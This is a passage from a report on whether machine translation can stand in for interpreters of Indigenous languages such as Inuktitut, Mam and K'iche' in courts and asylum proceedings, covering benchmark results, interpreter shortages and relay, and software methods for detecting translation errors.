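Professional translators have informally tested the main commercial tools for Inuktitut. Google added Inuktut, its name for the family of Inuit languages, in late 2024. When Napayok-Short typed "legally, my hands are tied", the result meant that her hands were tied up with rope. Williams reports in *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’* that she was still impressed by how close it came, but advised users to avoid complicated texts and have everything double-checked. Jeannie Nayoumealuk, a translator from Nunavik in northern Quebec, found that the tool translated her self-introduction into a sentence any Inuktitut speaker could understand, though it was not in her dialect.

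The Nunavut government hired the translator Jeela Palluq-Cloutier to rate Microsoft's translations when the company planned to add Inuktitut to its Translator app in 2022. Russell (2025), in *Found in translation*, reports some of the errors she found, the first two of which she scored at zero:

| English | What the Inuktitut meant |
|---|---|
| "War in Afghanistan" | "Pandemic outbreak in Arviat" |
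| "Prime rib" | "Prime minister" |
| "Condo" | "Condom" |

Microsoft had trained the system largely on public documents, which presumably discussed outbreaks in Arviat, a town in Nunavut, more often than foreign wars. The Inuktitut for "pandemic outbreak in Arviat" could also pass for an ordinary sentence in a government document.

Palluq-Cloutier found these errors during development, so they are poor evidence about the finished product. She later used it in a dental office in Quebec to translate French after-care instructions, and understood the Inuktitut perfectly. Such instructions are probably much closer to public-service documents than a witness's account of a fight is.

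### GPT-5 against specialised systems

In January 2026, Zamir and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, testing general-purpose models, Microsoft's Azure Translator and a small system of their own on Inuktitut. The material came from news articles, children's books and the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature.

| System | Inuktitut to English, chrF++ | English to Inuktitut, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
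| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5, given five sample translations | 35.7 | 29.2 |
| Azure Translator | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Zamir and colleagues' system | 51.2 | 45.7 |

The specialised systems did clearly better, especially when translating into Inuktitut. The researchers' own system had an advantage because they trained it on material from the same kinds of sources as the test. But Azure, which they were not trying to promote, also beat GPT-5 by a wide margin.

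GPT-5 also scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o when translating into Inuktitut. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the strongest general-purpose model in any of these translation tests, and the models of late 2026 may well have closed part of the gap. Until someone tests them, a court has no basis for assuming that a model that interprets Spanish very well can also interpret Inuktitut adequately.

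Extra training can sometimes improve translation more than using a bigger model. Zamir and colleagues adapted a model with four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to Māori. It scored 48.5 when translating into Māori, while a general model from the same family, nearly seven times its size, scored 41.5.

### What "1,600 languages" means

Omnilingual MT, the Meta system that rarely added insults in the toxicity test described earlier, covers more languages than any other system tested. Its translations are much worse for languages with less data. On a test set written for the purpose, Alastruey and colleagues report a chrF++ score of 65.1 into English for the languages with the most data, 27.6 for those with very little and 21.6 for those with none. Out of English, the corresponding scores are 60.7, 18.8 and 12.6.

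They also estimated how many languages the system translates "well enough", on a scale of 1 to 5 where 2.5 means roughly that most sentences keep their core meaning. One version reached 2.5 when translating into English from 440 of 1,560 languages, about twice as many as NLLB-200. Only about 130 languages reached 3.5, which they call good, and NLLB-200 reached that score for about as many.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would translate in legal settings. Software estimated the ratings, and all the sentences came from the Bible. English Bible verses are so common in training data that a model may complete a verse from a few recognisable words, which it could not do with a witness's account of an assault.

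Human raters gave the system's translations an average score of 3.38 across 57 language pairs, compared with 2.67 for the strongest competitor. This is progress, especially for translation into languages with little data, where the average rose from 1.61 to 2.99. But most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and from Purepecha, another Mexican language, into Spanish received the lowest possible score. The team also chose 20 languages that the system handled badly, including Mam, for extra work. More training, combined with similar translations supplied as examples, raised the average score for translation from those languages into English from 29.9 to 36.7.

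Alastruey and colleagues also found that all the models sometimes produced output in the wrong language. A judge relying on a model to speak to a Mam speaker would not notice this mistake, though the Mam speaker would notice it immediately.

### The AmericasNLP competitions

In the 2025 contest run by AmericasNLP, a research workshop, teams translated between Spanish and 13 Indigenous languages of the Americas. The organisers' adaptation of NLLB-200 scored between 12.8 (Otomí) and 36.8 (Awajun) when translating from Spanish, and between 18.8 (Rarámuri) and 47.8 (Shipibo-Konibo) when translating into Spanish. Only one team beat it, for one language in each direction.

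De Gibert and colleagues conclude that translation into these languages has plateaued with the data available. Large language models helped mainly with Spanish output, by making it more grammatical. But in court, polished Spanish can hide the fact that a Quechua sentence was misunderstood.

The Chatino material in the contest came from Mexican court proceedings, so it is the closest thing to a courtroom test. The organisers' system scored about 36 in both directions. There was no human rating, and the score alone doesn't measure whether the translations preserved who did what to whom. The organisers warn against using any of the systems to solve real-world problems.

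The 2026 contest replaced translation with writing captions in five languages for pictures of Indigenous cultures. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui et al., 2026) describes the task as "largely unsolved". Human evaluators found the best captions understandable but lacking in detail and knowledge of the culture. The results can't be compared with the 2025 scores, because captioning also requires recognising what is in the picture.

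### Going through Spanish or English

When no system translates directly between two languages, software can chain two systems through a third language. This is called pivoting, the machine equivalent of relay interpreting. Pinhanez and colleagues used pivoting in a writing assistant for high school students in a Guarani Mbya community. Their own model translated Guarani Mbya into English, and a commercial service translated the English into Portuguese.

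Pivoting gives speakers of small languages access to much stronger models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did far worse on a multiple-choice test in Inuktitut than in English. When Zamir and colleagues first translated the questions into English with their own system, accuracy rose by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points but remained lower than on the original English questions.

As with human relay, the second step passes on any errors from the first. The middle language can also remove a distinction that the other two share. Aymara, like Quechua, has separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that excludes them. If a Quechua sentence reaches an Aymara speaker through Spanish, either word becomes "nosotros", and the second system has to guess which Aymara word to use.

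Machine translation is also used to create training data. Dhawan and colleagues had NLLB-200 translate Spanish picture captions into Aymara, which added 29,000 pairs to the existing 6,531. The Aymara score rose from 26.9 to 30.8, but more than 80% of the examples now came from a model whose Aymara was imperfect. Carraro and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 translate *The Little Prince* from French into Portuguese and paired the result with a human Nheengatu translation. Adding these pairs slightly lowered their model's score, perhaps because they duplicated French–Nheengatu pairs already in the training data.

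### A place on the list is not a test

Nheengatu was missing from Google Translate and from Omnilingual MT's 1,600 languages in August 2026. Another open model, OmniTranslate, lists it, but its developer has published no results for the language. A court clerk who checks only which languages each system supports would conclude that OmniTranslate is the safest choice without knowing how well it translates Nheengatu.

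The existing results cover text, not live speech. The "speech" in the Nheengatu study consists of human transcripts, cut at each pause into segments with a median length of four words. The Inuktitut comparison, Omnilingual MT's scores and the 2025 contest also used written sentences. Microsoft's app can read its Inuktitut translations aloud, but it is still translating text. A live system would first have to recognise an elderly speaker's words, often mixed with Spanish or English, in a noisy room, and recognition errors would lower the scores above. Meta has released a speech recogniser that could supply Omnilingual MT with text. Alastruey and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

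## What are the options when no qualified Indigenous-language interpreter can be found?

A court that can't trust a machine to interpret Mam still has to decide how to proceed when a Mam speaker appears. The best-documented responses come from US immigration proceedings, where officials have treated Mayan-language speakers as Spanish speakers, reached interpreters by telephone, used interpreters from other towns, relayed the interpretation through Spanish or postponed the hearing. A machine would usually replace one of these arrangements, so comparing it only with a qualified interpreter in the room would be unfair.

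### Spanish speakers on paper

In 2005 an Akateko speaker from Guatemala told US border agents that she was afraid to go home. To decide whether she could go on to seek asylum, they held a credible fear interview in Spanish, which she only partly understood, and then turned her away. She came back in 2015 and passed the interview, but her earlier removal permanently barred her from asylum, so she could get only a more limited protection (Pacheco, 2026, *Lost in Translation*).

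*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) uses government data and ten interviews with legal advocates and language professionals to explain how such mistakes happen. Officials often assume that everyone from Guatemala speaks Spanish. Many Indigenous people go along with this because in Guatemala they have always had to deal with the state in Spanish and have faced discrimination for speaking it poorly. They may know enough Spanish for a market stall but far too little to describe persecution. During one applicant's interview, a lawyer got the officer to ask him what day it was, and he answered something like "my brother". The Spanish interpreter had not reported that his answers made no sense.

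The government's posters for identifying a person's language don't help much. The main one lists four Indigenous languages, including Mam, K'iche' and Q'anjob'al. It omits Q'eqchi', which nearly 2,500 asylum applicants spoke between 2000 and 2022, but includes Welsh and Icelandic, which had at most three applicants each. The Department of Homeland Security's *Indigenous Language Identification Poster* (2016) names 19 languages, but its questions are in Spanish ("¿Habla Mam?"). Translating them into Mam would help few Mam speakers, since linguists estimate that no more than 5% of native speakers can read the language. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which runs immigration detention, has an audio version, but people are asked to raise their hands in front of everyone else.

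Asking where someone comes from is probably more useful. The US National Center for Farmworker Health (NCFH, 2025) recommends asking for the department (province) and the town or village. The department alone may not be enough to identify the language, since Huehuetenango, for example, has seven Indigenous languages.

### How many people does this affect?

Mam was the ninth most common language in US immigration courts in fiscal year 2016 and K'iche' the tenth, although neither had been in the top 25 five years earlier, according to Reporting Texas' *Increase in Guatemalan Migrants Spurs Need for Mayan Speakers*. Q'anjob'al had joined them in the top 25 by 2019. Becker gives more recent figures for the share of asylum cases that speakers of each language lost:

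| Language on record | 2000 to mid-2025 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mam | 50% | Not given |
| K'iche' | 83% | 75% |
| Q'anjob'al | 86% | 79% |
| Q'eqchi' | 87% | 73% |
| Spanish | 74% | 59% |
| All languages | 58% | 48% |

These figures can't show how many people lost because of language, since applicants from different countries bring different kinds of claims and the court's location greatly affects the outcome. Becker attributes the low figure for Mam to the large Mam community in Oakland, whose cases often go to the San Francisco court. That court refused 19% of asylum claims in 2023, far below the national average.

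A lack of lawyers may not explain much of the gap either. TRAC, a research project that obtains court records, found that 39% of 531 Q'eqchi' speakers had a lawyer in cases completed early in fiscal year 2025, compared with 38% of everyone and 34% of Spanish speakers (*Noncitizen Access to Legal Counsel in Immigration Court Differs by Language Spoken*, 2025).

Estimates of the share of arrivals at the US-Mexico border who speak an Indigenous language range from 10% to 44%, partly because they describe different groups. The 44% figure comes from interviews with 39 people in two shelters, and the 10% figure from the clients of a legal-aid project in Texas. Surveys of shelters in Arizona found that 19% to 29% of adults spoke an Indigenous language, which is probably a better guide to that region than either extreme, though not to the whole border.

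TRAC's *40 Languages Spoken Among Asylum Seekers with Pending MPP Cases* (2021) covers a programme that made asylum applicants wait in Mexico. Official records listed an Indigenous or other rare language for only 337 of its 29,423 pending cases (1.1%), including 71 for Mam, 59 for K'iche' and 25 for Q'anjob'al. Becker estimates that a much larger share of the people in the programme, 5.6%, spoke only an Indigenous language. She multiplied the number of people from each country by the share of its population that doesn't speak Spanish.

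The same method suggests that ICE detained about 36,000 such people in 2019. ICE reported only 1,600 requests for Indigenous-language services that year and met fewer than half of them. The method assumes that people migrate at the same rate whether or not they speak Spanish. CLEAR Global's *Language data for Guatemala* also warns that the country's census can't show whether anyone speaks only an Indigenous language. The estimate is therefore rough, but it would have to be more than 20 times too high for 1,600 requests to cover everyone.

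### "Heel" or "ankle"

Finding a Mam interpreter may not be enough, because Mam has three major dialects and people from different townships sometimes can't understand each other. Even if an interpreter has travelled widely enough to understand a villager's dialect, the villager may not understand the interpreter's.

One of Becker's interviewees described a woman who told a court about an injury from domestic abuse. She used the same Mam word both times, but the first interpreter translated it as "heel" and a later one, who spoke a different variety of Mam, translated it as "ankle". The judge found her not credible and ordered her removal. The story is second-hand and Becker doesn't identify the case, but it shows how two competent interpreters could produce contradictions that damage asylum claims.

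Relay adds another opportunity for error. If the errors are independent, the share of details that survive is roughly:

share intact after relay = share intact after step 1 × share intact after step 2

Two interpreters working in relay who each convey 95% of the details correctly would together convey about 90%. A good pair can do better by checking with each other, and one advocate told Becker that relay can work well when everyone is used to it.

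Interpreting is harder over a telephone. Pacheco describes the case of Kira, a Mayan woman whom gangs had beaten. Her first asylum hearing used a video link and a three-way telephone relay through Spanish. Her lawyers found critical errors and secured a second hearing, but she won asylum only after a third. In 2023 New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a presumption in favour of in-person interpreting at criminal trials, partly because a Kaqchikel interpreter had testified that interpreting that language by video was not the same as doing it in person.

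### Waiting, or asking a relative

A court can also wait for the right interpreter. WRAL's 2019 report *Anyone speak K'iche' or Mam?* describes immigration courts with too few interpreters for people who speak only Indigenous languages. The shortage was adding to delays in a system that already had a backlog of more than 800,000 cases. A long wait may be tolerable for someone living with family, but it is much worse for someone in detention with nobody to talk to. The director of a shelter in the Mexican border city of Ciudad Juárez said most Indigenous migrants there got tired of waiting for an interpreter and went home. In 2016 an advisory committee to the Department of Homeland Security recommended keeping people out of detention if their languages caused such difficulties, which would make waiting much fairer.

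Officials in a hurry have used children, labourers and other detainees as interpreters. In *Matter of Tomas* (1987), an immigration appeals board overturned a removal order because the judge had used a couple's 15-year-old daughter as their Q'anjob'al interpreter. If the testimony involves rape, a mother may not want to give it in front of her daughter, who may not want to repeat it.

Applicants also bring relatives to asylum office interviews, where the government doesn't provide an interpreter. A professional interpreter can cost about $1,000 per interview in San Francisco, according to the local news site Mission Local. In April 2024, the ACLU, joined by the American Translators Association, requested rules on providing interpreters at these interviews in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Promulgate Regulations Governing the Provision of Interpreters*.

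Untrained help can still be valuable. Pacheco describes a Mam-speaking teenager in detention who signed papers he couldn't understand. Another detainee, who spoke Mam and Spanish, told him he had signed his own deportation order. This explanation came too late, but no official had explained the papers to him.

Paying a company doesn't guarantee a qualified interpreter either. Oswaldo Martín, a well-known Mam interpreter, deliberately made serious errors in a test for Lionbridge, which supplies interpreters to immigration courts. The company still offered him a job.

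### When accurate words still mislead

María Luz García, a linguistic anthropologist whose work Becker discusses, has found that Maya speakers have firm storytelling conventions that differ from those of a courtroom. A narrative may circle back in time instead of moving from one date to the next. Speakers also tend to repeat a question before answering it. If an officer interrupts an applicant's account of an attack to ask about her job, she may see no connection and continue her story. The officer then thinks she is refusing to answer a simple question.

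Correct interpreting can't put the applicant's story in chronological order, because rearranging it would be a serious form of smoothing. The officer can help by letting the applicant finish before asking for dates, and by accepting a harvest or a religious festival as a way to date an event.

The other problem is that people may say "yes" to a question regardless of whether they agree with it or have even understood it. Linguists in Australia call this gratuitous concurrence. One of them, Diana Eades, has studied it among Aboriginal people in police interviews and courts. A person may say yes to be polite, to show willingness to an official or to end the questioning.

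In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice Forster of the Supreme Court of Australia's Northern Territory set out guidelines for questioning Aboriginal suspects, warning that many would give whatever answer they thought the questioner wanted. Under the guidelines, police should provide an interpreter for anyone not fluent in English and avoid questions that suggest an answer. When police explain the right to silence, they should ask suspects to explain it back in their own words, because answering "yes" doesn't show that they have understood.

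In 2017 Western Australia's Court of Appeal overturned the manslaughter conviction of Gene Gibson, a young Aboriginal man from a remote desert community who had pleaded guilty. The court found that his limited English and cognitive impairments had undermined his understanding of the legal process. Nobody can say how much of his apparent agreement, including his plea, was gratuitous concurrence (saying yes regardless of whether one understands or agrees).

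If a lawyer asks, "You were angry with him, weren't you?" and the witness says yes only to be agreeable, a faithful interpreter must also say "yes", and so would a perfect machine. Again, the remedy is for the questioner to ask what happened instead of offering a statement to accept. A judge shouldn't assume that every yes from an Aboriginal witness is empty, since that would be unfair to people who mean it. The Maya speakers in Becker's study mostly went along with the use of Spanish, often out of fear, so the Australian findings may not apply directly to them.

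Australia also treats the supply of interpreters as more of a public responsibility. The Northern Territory government has run an Aboriginal Interpreter Service since 2000, although it can't always find someone for every language. Guatemala has struggled to supply interpreters despite having the speakers. *Language Access in Immigration Court* (Boles, 2022) cites a UN mission's count of 60 court interpreters in the regions with Indigenous majorities. The mission left in 2004, so the number is old.

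### Safeguards for an exceptional arrangement

Under CEPEJ's fourth guideline, a court may depart from normal standards only if it can't find a qualified interpreter within a reasonable time. Its examples suggest that the court should search further afield first. A court in Vienna without a Somali interpreter appoints an authorised interpreter from Berlin, who works remotely. In an urgent hearing in Tigré, a language of Eritrea, the court finds no qualified interpreter at home or abroad and uses a bilingual member of the community.

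The judge checks that this person is independent and explains the limits of the role. Everyone speaks slowly and in short turns, and the court records sound and video if the law allows. The court notes in the case file why it made the exception, how it checked the person's competence and what safeguards it used.

CEPEJ considers relay interpreting through a middle language a last resort. Both interpreters should receive the case file, prepare a shared glossary, and sit where they can see each other and clear up problems. The first interpreter is responsible for the rendition into the middle language and the second for the rendition from it.

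These rules are sensible, but the competence check is weak when nobody in court knows the language. CEPEJ suggests holding short conversations, including with the parties, and watching whether the exchange seems coherent. This could catch an answer like "my brother", but not an interpreter confusing "heel" with "ankle". Short turns also help an untrained interpreter, but they are less suited to Maya storytelling. CEPEJ's seventh guideline describes an asylum hearing in which the applicant gives her full account without interruption through simultaneous interpreting, and questions come afterwards. Few untrained bilinguals could interpret this way, so a court may have to choose between having each sentence interpreted accurately and letting the speaker give a natural account.

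The table includes machines, although the fourth guideline's examples of exceptional measures do not. The table's last column is a judgement about where each option is defensible.

| Option | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The right interpreter may become available | People give up, especially in detention | The applicant is free and the delay has a limit |
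| Relay | It reaches many more languages | The second interpreter can't detect the first one's errors | Both interpreters are qualified and the court records every step |
| Untrained bilingual | Someone can help today | Omissions, advice, family ties | Practical matters, or an urgent hearing with CEPEJ's safeguards |
| Machine alone | It is immediate and cheap | The wrong variety, or errors nobody notices | Finding out what someone needs, but not taking evidence |
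| Machine, then human review | The reviewer can work later and elsewhere | The decision comes before the review | Written statements and recorded accounts that can wait |

Human review of machine interpreting requires someone who knows the language, so it doesn't solve the shortage. But a Mam speaker in Guatemala could check a recording overnight even if she couldn't attend a hearing in Texas. She could also translate the recording herself. A machine draft would save her time only if it were good enough to correct, which is doubtful for languages where most machine output is poor.

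### Is a machine better than nothing?

Katy Felkner, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, began building K'iche' translation for legal-aid groups because many of them couldn't afford interpreters. *Lost in Translation at the Border* (Dawson, 2022) reports that without a common language, a group can't advise someone before the credible fear interview, and a person who can't explain the danger at home may never get to apply for asylum. Even a rough translation might let a lawyer learn that a client is afraid of her husband, not a gang.

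Felkner had only about 15,000 sentence pairs for English and K'iche' and 8,000 for Spanish and K'iche', compared with 13 million for her Spanish–English comparison model. She first trained a model on English and Spanish, then adapted it to K'iche' and Spanish. Researchers had rarely tried this approach with so little text, and Felkner found the results promising. She also made training sentences from 1970s grammar books and by swapping nouns in Bible verses.

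The system translated only text, and speech translation was a goal for years later. This seriously limits its use, because only 5% to 10% of K'iche' speakers can read the language, and those who speak no Spanish are probably the least likely to have learned to read it. A legal-aid group would need someone to read the output aloud, or a synthetic voice that K'iche' speakers can understand.

Critics object that a poor tool removes the pressure to hire human interpreters. Sonya Rao, a scholar whom Becker cites, argues that companies often create interpreter shortages by refusing to pay market rates, and that many Indigenous interpreters are easy to find. The US government found speakers of some Indigenous languages for radio announcements telling Central Americans not to come. For some languages, though, the shortage is real. None of Texas's 435 licensed court interpreters was licensed for a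 Mayan language when Reporting Texas counted.

The Irish plan to save money with AI translators makes it reasonable to predict that machines would reduce hiring. The objection also has a legal side. If a court has no interpreter, the gap is visible and a lawyer can appeal, as in *Matter of Tomas*. A fluent machine rendition would hide that gap, and the applicant would have to prove that the rendition was wrong.

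The argument that a rough interpretation is better than nothing is stronger in a lawyer's office than in a hearing. The lawyer is on the client's side and can ask again later with an interpreter, but an officer may use the same rough interpretation to refuse the claim.

### Who controls the language data?

A better K'iche' system would need many more recordings and texts from K'iche' speakers. Indigenous groups increasingly insist on deciding who collects such material, what it is for and who profits from it. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which include collective benefit and Indigenous authority over the data.

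In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from Māori speakers in ten days and used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. It has declined to give the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use of them. The Waitangi Tribunal found in 1986 that the Māori language is one of the treasured things that the Treaty of Waitangi protects.

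Such control can slow development, since outside researchers may get less data. It can also make a tool more useful, because speakers can choose the varieties and legal terms. Asylum recordings need particular care because listeners in a small language community may recognise a voice or a story, and an applicant who needs protection cannot easily refuse consent.

### Uses that both sides might accept

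Felkner proposes only rough translation for groups that help applicants, with a lawyer in the conversation. Some Indigenous-language translators have accepted uses that carry even less risk. Palluq-Cloutier used Microsoft's Inuktitut tool for dental instructions, and Napayok-Short advised people to have Google's output double-checked. CEPEJ recognises that technology can help professional interpreters prepare and manage terminology. Appointment reminders, glossaries and first conversations that a human interpreter later repeats could therefore be acceptable to many people on both sides, if the community agrees to the use of its data.

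The hardest case is an asylum screening interview where no interpreter can be found and the applicant would otherwise stay in detention. An officer could use a machine interpretation to let her proceed, but could refuse her only after a qualified interpreter has heard her account. Some weak claims would get through, but passing the screening only allows a person to apply for asylum, and a judge would still decide the claim.

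## Can software detect a change of meaning?

An officer who has to wait weeks for a Mam interpreter might want software to flag doubtful passages in the meantime. Several methods exist, but researchers developed nearly all of them for written text. In a hearing, these methods would compare the translation with a transcript of the speaker's words, so they could not detect a speech recognition error in the transcript, such as "tomó" for "tocó". In Ding's comparison, most of the major machine errors on the prepared speech seemed to start with recognition errors.

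### Sixteen real errors in 65 flags

Suppose a machine interprets 1,000 segments of testimony and materially changes the meaning of 20. A detector catches 80% of those changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

real changes flagged = 20 × 0.80 = 16

false alarms = 980 × 0.05 = 49

About one in four of the detector's 65 flags marks a real change of meaning, and the detector misses four such changes. Accuracy is a poor way to judge it, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on about 98% of segments, compared with about 94.7% for this one.

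If each segment lasts ten seconds, a flag would interrupt a live hearing about every two and a half minutes, usually as a false alarm. A judge would probably soon start to ignore the flags. Listeners would already have heard the rendition by the time a flag appeared, and without a human interpreter the judge could only ask the witness again through the same machine.

The detector is much more useful for later review. A bilingual reviewer who checks the 65 flagged segments finds 16 changes, whereas 65 segments chosen at random would contain one or two. If she had time to check more segments, she could make the detector more sensitive. If it caught 95% of the changes and wrongly flagged 20% of the unchanged segments, she would check 215 segments and miss one change. But she still couldn't certify the unflagged segments as correct, and the missed change could decide the case.

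The 2% error rate is invented but plausible. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) estimated that 2.9% of 46,479 machine translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture, contained a major error. The rate for live speech could be higher or lower.

### Translating the rendition back

Back-translation exposed the bad Spanish in the Kansas traffic stop, where "Can I search the car" came back as "Can I find the car". The method mainly helps the speaker. A judge can read her own question after it has been translated into Mam and back, but the back-translation of the witness's answer is in Mam, so only the witness could check it, probably by listening to a synthetic voice.

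Back-translation can also hide an error in the first translation. The asylum applicant called her abusive father "mi jefe", which was translated as "my boss". The usual Spanish for "my boss" is "mi jefe", so the back-translation would match her words exactly. It can also hide a wrong gender, since both "he touched my arm" and "she touched my arm" can become "me tocó el brazo".

In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) measured this effect in farm machinery manuals by planting 5,332 errors, such as "should" for "must" or a missing "not", in translations into 24 languages. A small language model then translated the sentences back into English. Before training on the manufacturer's other manuals, its back-translations still showed 94% of the weakened obligations. After training, they showed only 30%, because the model tended to restore the wording that such manuals normally use. Its score on COMET, a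 common measure of translation quality, rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a buyer relying on that score would have chosen the worse checker. If a court trained a back-translator on its own standard warnings, a badly translated warning could likewise come back with the correct wording.

Oksanen describes mixed results from studies of people using back-translation. In a study of 52 users, back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. In another, with physicians, it caught a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did.

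### Scoring a translation without a correct version

Quality estimation software usually turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which should be similar when the meanings are similar. It uses these to predict the score a human rater would give. It learns to do this from translations that people have rated, mostly in major languages.

The embeddings can be useless for a language the software was barely trained on. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested COMET and similar measures, which also use a human reference translation, on two West African languages. COMET gave its highest Fongbe score, 0.432, to Qwen2.5-7B, whose output shared almost no wording with the references. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.356, although native speakers ranked it first of the three systems they rated.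 The language model underlying these measures gave nearly identical embeddings to sentences with different meanings. Some of the reference translations were also faulty, including one in Chinese, which makes all the scores less certain.

Even without fine-tuning on Esperanto, learned measures agreed with human judges better than word-overlap measures did in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026). Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, which probably helped. A larger comparison, *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), tested 29 measures in six Indian languages. For translation, they reflected fluency better than content, but content matters more in court.

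General-purpose language models can also score translations, and they have produced the best recent result. Metzger asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Pali translations from 0 to 100, showing them only the Pali and the English. In a sample of 3,000 translations with 207 major errors, the 10% with the lowest average ratings contained 169 of those errors (81.6%). A conventional quality estimation model did barely better than chance.

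The figure is somewhat inflated because the same three models had decided which translations contained major errors, though they had a human translation to help them at that stage. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations by hand, and against those labels the models' ratings were still the best signal that needed no human translation. Ratings from models about as strong as the ones translating were clearly less useful. A court that already interprets with the best available model may therefore have no stronger one to check it.

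### Asking a model whether the meaning changed

In critical error detection, a model compares a translation with its source and indicates whether the translation contains a serious change of meaning, instead of giving a score. Chopra and colleagues tested 11 models on English sentences with German translations. Six were general-purpose language models, which they tested first with instructions only and then with a few examples added. They also trained three of the six on about 170,000 labelled pairs.

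The models' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, this measure gives no credit to a detector that never flags anything. The hypothetical detector with 65 flags would score 0.43, though this score also depends on how common errors are.

| Model | WMT-21 (subtler changes) | WMT-22 (clearer errors) | SynCED-EnDe (synthetic errors) |
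|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| XLM-R-large, an older type of model | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on synthetic errors but poor on subtler ones, where no model scored above 0.51. According to Oksanen, the best English–German entry in the original 2021 competition reached 0.55, so the newer models show no clear progress on subtle errors, although the test sentences may have differed. On WMT-21, the older XLM-R-large also beat every language model that had no special training. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o and may do considerably better on subtle errors, but a near-perfect score on synthetic ones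 would be weak evidence that they do.

In their more detailed instructions, Chopra and colleagues also tell the models to report no error when in doubt. This default is reasonable for ordinary text, most of which is translated well enough, but someone reviewing an asylum statement would probably want the models to report an error when in doubt.

Oksanen also trained the small model from the farm-machinery study to check translations directly, and this worked far better than back-translation. The table gives the share of planted errors that each method revealed.

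| Planted error | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after training | Direct check, before training | Direct check, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| "Not" removed | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Unit changed | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| All six types | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |

The trained checker also flagged 3.4% of the unmodified translations. With 20 changes in 1,000 segments, those rates would give about 18 correct flags and 33 false ones, clearly better than the invented detector. But each test sentence contained exactly one planted error, of a type included in the checker's training, and the errors that machines make in real translations are less regular. When Oksanen examined the checker's alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false because the same meaning was worded differently in Finnish.

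### Comparing two sets of answers

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) presents a method for English speakers who need to judge a translation into a language they can't read. One language model lists the facts in the English sentence. Another writes questions about them and answers each question twice, first from the original and then from a back-translation. Different answers suggest an error. A Spanish version could check the rendition of what the witness in the corridor said, using a question about what the man did to her arm. The answer might be "touched" from her words and "grabbed" from the rendition. A lost "I think" is harder to catch, because the software would need a question about how sure she was.

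The method did fairly well on medical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. Its decisions to accept or reject a translation matched those based on the translators' marks in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for directly comparing the back-translation with the source. But translations with critical errors scored 0.688 on average, hardly lower than the 0.736 for those with only negligible errors. The gap was much wider for planted errors, where misspellings scored 0.815 and altered meanings 0.496. The method also had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", which Ki and colleagues class as minor but a court might not.

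Ki and colleagues thought that a good back-translator was unlikely to hide errors and would at worst add new ones. Oksanen's results show that whether it hides errors depends on how developers train it, and even a good one could hide a mistranslation of "mi jefe". Still, a list of conflicting answers is more useful to a lawyer than a score, because it helps the lawyer decide what to ask the client next.

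### When several models disagree

Another approach is to have several systems translate the same passage and look for the odd one out. One audit used human translations as the yardstick instead. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four leading models translate 1,700 Pali passages for which three established English translations exist. They used embeddings to calculate how far each machine translation strayed:

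drift = distance of the machine translation from the average of the human ones ÷ average distance of the human translations from that average

A drift of 1 means the machine differs from the average about as much as the human translators do. Three other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, checked the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5 and classified each by majority vote as containing an error or not.

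| Drift | Translations | Valid | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Among these unusual translations, the share with major errors ranged from 4.0% for GPT-5.5 to 27.6% for Grok 4.3. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, the tempter in Buddhist scripture, promise their father that they will capture the Buddha. One model translated their words as "we will bind you", which made their father the captive. The English is fluent, and a reader who doesn't know Pali would have no reason to doubt it.

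One of the researchers also labelled 300 translations by hand to test the panel. The panel correctly identified 10 of the 15 major errors and classed the other five as minor. It missed about half of all errors, mostly minor ones that it accepted as valid. That may be tolerable in a religious text, but a "minor" difference between two accounts can damage an asylum claim.

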